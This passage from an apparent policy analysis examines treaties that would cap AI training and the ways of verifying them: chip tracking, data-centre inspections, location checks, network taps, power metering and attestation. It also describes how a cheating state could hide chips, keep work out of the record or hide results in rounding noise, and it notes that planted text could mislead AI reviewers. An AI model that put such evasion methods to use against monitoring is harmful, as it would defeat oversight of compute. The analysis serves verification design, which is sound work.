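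Tests also become too easy as AI systems improve. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. Kokotajlo considers this one of the most compelling trends for forecasting, but notes that the benchmark has saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. A limit on yearly progress in such scores could then no longer be monitored. The parties would need a supply of harder tests, and someone would have to decide how the new scores relate to the old ones.

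The *AI 2040* scenario includes a dispute of this kind. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills while in use. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable. American regulators want a ban, because testing a model's safety before release provides little information about how safe it will be as it keeps learning. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

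*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that this is not much of an agreement. Treaties usually give states a procedure for settling disputes, so that the outcome does not depend entirely on who can threaten more. Plan A has detailed arrangements for destroying chips if the deal collapses, but none for deciding which training methods to prohibit. The critique adds that any procedure acceptable to one side might be unacceptable to the other. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and that he would welcome a better proposal. He also argued that handling disputes case by case would still be an improvement if everyone could see what was going on. That may be true, but governments would be asked to expose a large part of their economies to a rival before they knew how that rival would decide what counts as a breach.

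Numerical caps reduce such arguments but do not end them. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Although the limit was clear, the Reagan administration used seismic readings in the 1980s to accuse Moscow of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the administration had misjudged the geology of the Soviet test site. Under a FLOP cap, the dispute would probably be over what share of computing capacity had been used. To avoid another dispute, Scher and colleagues count operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by changing the number format.

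### Equal limits and unequal positions

The same rule can help one country and hurt another. Suppose state A has a million H100-equivalents and state B has 200,000.

| Rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Same cap of 500,000 for both | Must give up half | May grow to 500,000 |
| Freeze at current levels | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| One doubling a year, after three years | 8,000,000 | 1,600,000 |

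The equal cap removes A's lead, the freeze preserves it, and equal growth keeps the ratio at five to one while widening the gap from 800,000 to 6.4 million. Even a small difference in growth rates compounds over time. Alexander calculates that if two economies start equal and one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first will be nine times as large as the second after ten years.

Plan A's capability ceiling works like an equal cap, because the leader waits while others catch up. Alexander expects China to like this, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The critique questions this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, points to China's strength in robots, batteries and electricity, and suggests that a confident rising power may not think it needs such an invasive deal. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more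 reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind generally does. This is a fair reply, but it implies that the leader is the one that needs persuading, and the current leader is the United States, whose government is determined to stay ahead.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have a mixed effect on the American lead, though they list the loss of that lead among its drawbacks. American companies could no longer pull further ahead, but they could keep running the models they had already trained, while the draft would forbid a follower to train equivalent models. A follower could rent the leader's models or use open ones, but might not want to depend on either.

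States could negotiate unequal limits to reflect their positions, as the naval powers did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

### The benefits that limits would delay

The most common objection to all these limits is that they would withhold the benefits of better AI, which might speed up medical research and make goods cheaper. People who would have lived with an earlier cure will die during a pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft gives up beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Alexander, who supports a slowdown, concedes that blocking technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make.

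Proponents reply that current AI would remain available and that much of its value is still unused. Kokotajlo thinks that over the next 20 years, even today's models would transform society about as much as the internet did. Plan A promises faster growth with a slowdown than almost any economist expects without one. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. This answer assumes AI is as powerful as he believes. If it is less powerful, the economy will not double every year, and the limits will have delayed ordinary progress for little reason.

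Scher and colleagues argue for limits mainly from the size of the risk. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that governments regulate nuclear power strictly because of dangers hundreds of times less likely. But whether a limit is worth its cost also depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose, counting only money, that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 100 years of world output and that a ten-year pause would cost half a year's output for each year it lasted. The pause would cost five years of output in total, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. A pause that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would just break even, and one that collapsed after three years might fall well short of that.

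A limit is easy to justify on Kokotajlo's estimates. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, and he puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that superintelligence would bring anything near unlimited power. For someone who shares his view, the reduction in risk could be close to zero, and even a limit with small drawbacks would be hard to justify.

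## Finding and counting AI chips

A cap on training or total compute works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are, because a party could use undetected chips to violate it. Inspectors can search for secret data centres or track chips from the factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Few factories make advanced chips, whereas a secret data centre could be almost anywhere. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so several modest data centres may eventually be able to replace one large one.

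At each stage a party would declare something, and inspectors would need independent evidence to compare it with.

| Stage | What a party declares | What inspectors compare it with | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Wafers processed, working chips, serial numbers | Memory deliveries, packaging records, visits | Yes, if the host governments agree |
| Sale and shipping | Buyer, destination, any resale | Customs records at both ends, visits to buyers | Yes, though smugglers have evaded such checks |
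| Data centre | Chips on site, by type and serial number | Physical counts, seals, cameras, electricity meters | Yes, with access |
| Location reports | Where each chip is | Signed and timed replies from the chip | Partly; resisting a state needs more secure chips |
| Undeclared sites | Nothing | Satellite images, electricity records, informants | Yes, for large sites |

### At the factory

A chip factory makes dozens of copies of a large chip on each silicon wafer. Another plant packages the working copies with high-bandwidth memory, and a server maker then installs them, often eight per machine.

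To work out how many working chips a factory made, an inspector needs to know both how many wafers it processed and its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a year with room for 60 chips on each. At a yield of 70%, it makes 4.2 million working chips. If it reported a yield of 60%, it would declare 3.6 million and could divert the other 600,000.

Monitors could check declared chip production against memory makers' records. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a state would need three million undeclared stacks to make 600,000 undeclared H100s. At least one memory maker, probably in another country, would also have to falsify its records. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, with no alternative of comparable scale. They judge that tracking new chips is technically feasible today, partly because the parties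 could halt production if tracking failed.

Production records can be accurate about which chips were made and still list the wrong customer. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese company.

China's own production would need separate arrangements, because foreign suppliers' records would not cover the chips that Huawei can have made at SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories, and China would expect the same access to American ones. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory seems to limit how many AI chips China can finish, so its memory plants would be a good place to count output. As these plants expand, memory will stop limiting chip production, but inspectors could still compare memory deliveries with the number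 of finished chips.

The United States and China could not set up this system alone. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean. Getting places outside the two countries to cooperate would be harder than *Introducing Plan A* suggests when it describes them as "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, in particular, might not welcome inspectors from Beijing.

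### Sale, shipping and resale

Chip makers know who first buys their chips, but later owners are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. This figure combines an estimate of 530,000, based on chips that left legitimate channels, with one of 700,000, based on sales on the Chinese grey market. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected.

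Two of the cases behind the estimate show what a register of chips could reveal. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent many of them on to China. The servers had a legitimate buyer on paper, but prosecutors say the buyer had no room to store or use so many, which a visit might have revealed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 or so may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI allows for that in its model, but under an agreement the company would have to say where they were.

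Comparing two countries' customs records can also reveal signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries classify and value goods, so the gap is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, as Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025) reported. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, which would not be enough to follow millions of chips.

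Plan A would require factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections, and buyers would need government permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines and guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent. It also notes that the Trump administration introduced some related rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip makers' customers.

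Past smuggling is an imperfect guide to how an agreement would work. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to stop the trade. An agreement would oblige them to find and declare the chips, which should end the open market. But a government that wanted a secret stock of chips could still use the same brokers.

Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to trace because nobody has kept a full register of them, but their share of the world's computing capacity shrinks quickly as new chips are added. According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If governments began tracking every new chip today and growth continued at that rate, older chips would make up about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. That is a good reason to start recording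 production before states agree on limits. However, hidden older chips could still be used to train models, however small their share of the total.

### Counting chips in a data centre

Declarations could cover most of the world's AI chips quickly, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips exist and stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras.

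Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every machine. If a share *f* of the declared servers is missing or fake and inspectors examine *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one missing or fake server is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A site that declares 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers of eight chips each. A random sample of 300 servers has a 95% chance of revealing a shortfall of 1%, or about 1,000 chips. Inspectors could run a short test calculation on each sampled server, because an empty case with a serial number would pass a visual count.

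A count is valid only for the day of the visit. An owner could show the same chips at one site on Monday and another on Friday, so inspectors should record serial numbers and visit related sites at the same time. Between visits, tamper-evident seals on the racks would reveal whether anyone had removed a server, and cameras would cover the doors. Broken chips need replacing, so the operator would need a procedure for opening seals and accounting for the old parts. An electricity meter can help detect undeclared chips. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, so if a site declared that number but drew 20, the operator would need to explain the difference.

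Inspectors also have to count chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes about three months. The other four million would have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings, and a count of working data centres would miss them.

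Rented chips are hard to assign to one country, because a Chinese company can train a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia without importing anything. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The range is so wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure.

An agreement could avoid double counting by assigning each chip to the country where it is located. But a cap on the compute that China may *use* would also require cloud companies to identify their customers. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, this is necessary even to enforce existing American policy. If the host country is not a party to the agreement, inspectors would have no right to enter the data centre.

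### Chips that report their own location

A chip could also help prove its location. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it and send it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel both ways, a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* kilometres from the server.

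Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it 5 milliseconds after sending a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, since network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. Inspectors could narrow down the region further by using several servers in different places.

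Location checks expose less than an inspection does. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for them on exported chips, points out that they reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about what it computes. A military data centre could therefore prove that its chips were still in the country without giving its address. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use the location reports to show that they had not diverted their chips, which might reduce their paperwork.

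The key is the weak point, because a state could extract it from a chip in Shenzhen and put it in a cheap device in Johor, which could then reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think on-chip location reports probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on them. New chips could include that protection, and owners could add a second processor alongside older chips. Cruder software checks might already hinder commercial smugglers, who have fewer resources than a state. In either case, a chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre, so an inspector would have to go and look.

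### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight published proposals into three tasks. The first is to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, through inspectors, audits of training runs, limits built into hardware, and licences. The second is to bring all new chips under monitoring, through export controls, production caps and tracking. The third is to find hidden facilities, through physical signs such as heat and power use, or through documents and informants. They think the first two tasks remain feasible even if an agreement has to cover small amounts of compute, but at a higher cost. Finding hidden facilities fails first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

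The table combines their description of facilities with the time each facility would need for a training run. As in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the assumption is that chips work on 8-bit numbers at half capacity, so each H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
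| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts and above if nobody has tried to hide them. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. They acknowledge that one study cannot establish a firm lower limit and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection.

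How small a hidden site inspectors must be able to find depends on the cap on training compute. A site with 10,000 chips would need over three years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the cap in two of the eight proposals. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for sites as small as a shipping container.

More efficient chips will make the search harder. Figures for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.1 at the end of 2025. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 9,000 two years later.

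Electricity records can help find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Utilities would have to share their records, and a state could keep a data centre out of those records by generating its own power. Sensors might pick up vibration from an underground site's cooling equipment, but someone would first have to suspect the site in order to place them nearby. Informants may offer the best chance of finding smaller facilities, though these employ fewer people who could report them.

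Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They also do not ask how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These are large omissions when the agreement is between rivals. The comparison with medicines does not address mutual checking either, since an American drug factory does not have to admit inspectors chosen with China's consent.

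They also leave out consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale and used specialised AI chips. A warehouse full of the best gaming cards is a more realistic concern, but inspectors could watch for bulk purchases without monitoring anyone's laptop. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to double, Plan A would cap it or require manufacturers to redesign the chips to be useless for training AI.

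### How much could remain hidden

*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could secretly acquire if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.75% of the about 200 million that exist at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% of chips unlocated, which is close to the cautious end of the project's own range, but it is still a forecast of how well an untested system would work.

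Today's chip stock gives a sense of scale. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, there would be about 60 million by early December 2026. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of 50 to 73 million. If 1.5% were untracked, that would be

0.015 × 60 million = 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Under the table's assumptions, these chips working together would perform about 9 × 10^20 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in under 20 minutes, 10^26 in 31 hours and 10^27 in 13 days. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI 615,000.

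A secret project would be slower than this. It would need 90 sites to keep each one to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and connecting them would waste much of their capacity. At a tenth of the assumed efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 13 days. Dispersal also carries its own risks. If each site independently had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that all 90 went undiscovered would be 1%. The chances would not really be independent, though, since a state that hides one site well can probably hide others the same way.

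Nobody could confirm a figure of 98.5% with today's public data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that its individual estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it does not subtract retired chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than three times the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss. Even with access to factory records, a 2% error in a total of 60 million would be 1.2 million, enough to hide the whole untracked stock. The parties would have to know total production to within about 1% to expose a secret project of this size by subtraction.

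The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A would leave untracked. Some are not hidden from the Chinese government, which could find and declare many of them if it chose to. By 2029 they would be about 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million chips.

Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because it lets monitored projects keep advancing with far more compute than a secret project could have. A treaty that caps everyone at 10^24 FLOP has no such margin. A party that hid 1.5% of today's chips could exceed the cap within hours of switching them on, so the treaty would have to rely on finding the chips before anyone used them or catching the people who ran them.

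## Checking what known chips are used for

Once inspectors know where a party's chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. They need evidence that shows the kind of work without exposing the operator's models, training data or customers' messages.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things inspectors must confirm: that each declared workload is what the operator says it is, and that the same chips are not also running undeclared workloads. Most methods are good at confirming only one of the two.

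| Method | What inspectors collect | What they learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing samples | Fingerprints of the data centre's traffic | Whether recorded jobs match their descriptions | It cannot find unrecorded work |
| Measuring or limiting connections | The amount of data passing between groups of chips | Whether large-scale training is likely | Some kinds of training need little communication |
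| Metering power | Electricity use | A rough ceiling on total computing | The energy cost of an operation varies |
| Checking memory | Timed answers about what memory holds | Whether anything undeclared is stored there | It interrupts work, for hours if there are disks |
| Attestation | Signed statements from the chips | Which software a chip is running | Inspectors have to trust the chip's maker |

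### Recording work and recomputing samples

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches a design for two governments that have the best hackers in the world and do not trust each other. Suppose a bank asks a model to summarise a contract. The check would work like this:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits where a group of chips connects to the outside world. It puts the request and the reply through a hash function, and only the resulting short strings go to the inspectors.
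2. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it contains.
3. Days or months later, the inspectors pick some strings at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
4. These computers hash the data again. If the data is missing or produces a different string, the operator has failed the check.
5. The computers run the declared model on the bank's request and compare the result with the recorded reply. They also check whether the job was training or inference and whether the model is on an approved list.
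6. The inspectors receive a verdict. They never see the contract or the model.

The sealed group contains at least three computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree, so the two governments don't need a chip that they both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. In his design, the parts that both sides have to inspect are much simpler, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

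Training is harder to record than inference. When chips only run inference, one network tap can record the traffic entering and leaving a group of a few hundred, because little except text has to cross the group's boundary. A training run may span a whole cluster, so taps would have to surround the entire cluster or copy the much heavier traffic inside it. Inspectors could then recompute a few randomly chosen training steps.

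The engineering firm Amodo tested the hashing step in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with a link carrying about 400 gigabits a second if it used one of the faster hash functions and packets held at least 1,500 bytes. It fell behind on the smallest packets. Each link would need its own server, and the fastest links in AI data centres already carry 800 gigabits a second, with 1,600-gigabit links arriving this year.

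Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed computers. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation produced a given result and reveals nothing else about it. Proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. But inspectors need proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result.

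### How many samples are enough

The formula for sampling servers also works for workloads. If a share *f* of the recorded workloads is forbidden, *n* random samples all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is again about 5%, so the chance of detection is 95%. This chance is almost the same whether there are a million workloads or a billion, but it depends heavily on *f*. At *f* = 0.1%, 300 samples have only a 26% chance of finding a forbidden workload, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

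A cheating party would therefore want *f* to be small. If the record has one entry per job, a month-long training run might be a single entry among millions for short conversations. Inspectors can prevent this by sampling equal slices of chip time instead of jobs.

Spreading the forbidden work over a longer period does not help a cheat avoid detection either. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 operations a second as in the earlier examples, and inspectors draw 300 samples a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1% of the chips lasts about 12 days. Inspectors draw about 3,500 samples in that time and can expect to hit the run about 35 times. On 0.1% of the chips, the run lasts 116 days, and they can still expect to hit it about 35 times.

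It makes more sense for the cheat to keep the work out of the record altogether. The recorded *f* is then zero, whatever its true value, and no amount of sampling will find the violation. The cheat could also disguise the work so that it passes the checks. If each check has only a chance *s* of recognising a violation, the chance of missing it becomes (1 − *sf*)^*n*. With *s* at 50%, the 95% chance of detection in the example falls to 78%. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as an unsolved problem.

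The operator has to keep the original data, so inspectors can recheck old samples when better software becomes available. A disguise therefore has to survive future checks as well as present ones. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read the reconstructed records and judge what the work was for, though text planted in a record might mislead these systems.

### Identical computations with different results

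Recomputation is complicated because a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips add up enormous numbers of terms, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

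A tiny difference can make the model choose another word, which changes the rest of the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word. An inspector who reran prompts and required identical replies would often accuse honest operators.

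Their own method allows for some noise. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually adds an element of chance to its choice of each one. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers. For each possible token *i*, the inspector computes

score(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*),

where *l* is the model's own rating of the token, *g* is the shared random number and *T* sets how much chance matters. The operator should have chosen the token with the highest score. The inspector measures how far the recorded token falls short of that, then averages over many tokens. Honest rounding errors give a shortfall of zero nearly every time. The inspector can feed in the whole recorded reply at once, which is often three to five times faster than writing it again.

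More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation. Small deviations were harder to detect when the operator and the inspector used different types of chip, because results then differed more even when the operator was honest.

Any tolerance for small differences leaves an operator some room to cheat. Secret work is of little use unless its results leave the data centre, but an operator could hide them in permitted replies as small variations that look like rounding. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to measure how much information could be hidden like this. The better a permitted computation predicts each recorded token, the less hidden information the token can carry. The paper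 includes a plan for a prototype but no results.

Cankaya would rather remove the tolerance. If the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together, another computer can imitate the original rounding step by step. Of these details, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. He has done this for a small open model with four billion weights, using software he describes as an unoptimised proof of concept.

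Some mismatches would still be accidents. If one honest sample in a thousand failed, an inspector who took 300 samples a day at a site would get a false alarm there about every three days. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, since a cheat could otherwise blame every discovery on a malfunction.

### Traffic between chips

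The amount of traffic between chips gives inspectors some evidence of whether the chips are training a model or answering questions, and they can measure it without reading the traffic. In large-scale training, many copies of a model work on different data and must keep sharing the corrections to the weights that each calculates. Copies that only answer questions don't need to communicate with each other.

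*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of chips training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would exchange roughly 10^11 bytes a second with other groups, but would need to exchange only about 10^6 during inference. An agreement could therefore limit the speed of connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection just fast enough for text.

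Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 gigabytes a second |
| Training designed to communicate rarely | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The proposed limit is 1 megabyte a second, and every inference job stayed within it once the model had loaded. In the low-communication training, the servers shared their corrections once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still large enough to trigger the alarm.

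A limit on the speed of data transfer between groups of chips is a less effective barrier when training requires little communication. At 1 megabyte a second, transferring 10 terabytes takes 116 days, but transferring 100 gigabytes takes only 28 hours. If researchers find ways to train with even less communication, a fixed limit may stop very little training. It also does not prevent training that fits inside one group of chips, or show which model is answering queries.

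Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is another difficulty because it consists mostly of inference, with a small amount of conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. Developers now rely on it to teach models to reason, so this gap could matter more than the others. The prototype also ran as ordinary software on the operator's own servers, so the operator could falsify the readings. A treaty would need a separate device under guard.

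### Work left out of the record

Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to deal with unrecorded work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Ten thousand H100-equivalents supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 96% of them, the remaining 288,000 are enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, which is the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the site could not exceed it in a month even if it used all its chips for a single run.

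An electricity meter looks like an easy way to check the total, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose honest work might cost anything from *r*(low) to *r*(high) joules per operation. Inspectors have to accept the higher bill as honest, so an operator who does the declared work at the lower cost can spend the difference on something else. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, energy alone limits the hidden work to

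hidden operations ≤ declared operations × [*r*(high) − *r*(low)] / *r*(hidden),

where *r*(hidden) is the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation. The chips also need free time to do it.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work power monitoring could miss on A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule that matched the energy use of honest work hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed, and the operator accepted the strictest of the other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. Even so, 5.9% of the capacity of 10,000 H100s would exceed 10^24 operations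 in a month.

Inspectors can also check that a machine's memory has no room for an undeclared model. They send the machine a starting number, from which it calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to calculate the answers again. If the answers are right and on time, the machine must have stored the data, overwriting everything else. All the connected machines have to do this at the same time, or the operator could move a hidden file from one to another.

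Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from measurements on other hardware, that wiping the memory of one server unit in Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Including the unit's disks could bring the time to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down badly during long writes. The drive Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged 160.

These figures fall short of what may be necessary. According to the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, checks on inference would substantially slow secret training only if they accounted for more than 95% of computation, wiped memory every few minutes, or cut the capacity of hidden channels to below 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that did any of these. The best power result comes close to the first, but it assumes a perfect meter and restrictions that no operator has yet accepted.

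### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation would make much of this equipment unnecessary if both sides could rely on it. A chip with a private key can sign a statement that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a sealed area in the chip, called an enclave, and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that both technologies already exist. Inspectors would receive a signed statement that the chip was running an approved inference program, for example, and would learn nothing about the data.

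The statement is only as reliable as the chip that produces it. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that Nvidia had not built in a way to forge statements at the American government's request, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He advises the field to stop pursuing AI chips that two rivals can both trust.

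Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

### Six layers of evidence

Since each method has a serious weakness, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

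1. **Security features in the chips** record what the chips do, which leaves the least room for error if the chips are secure.
2. **Network taps** intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
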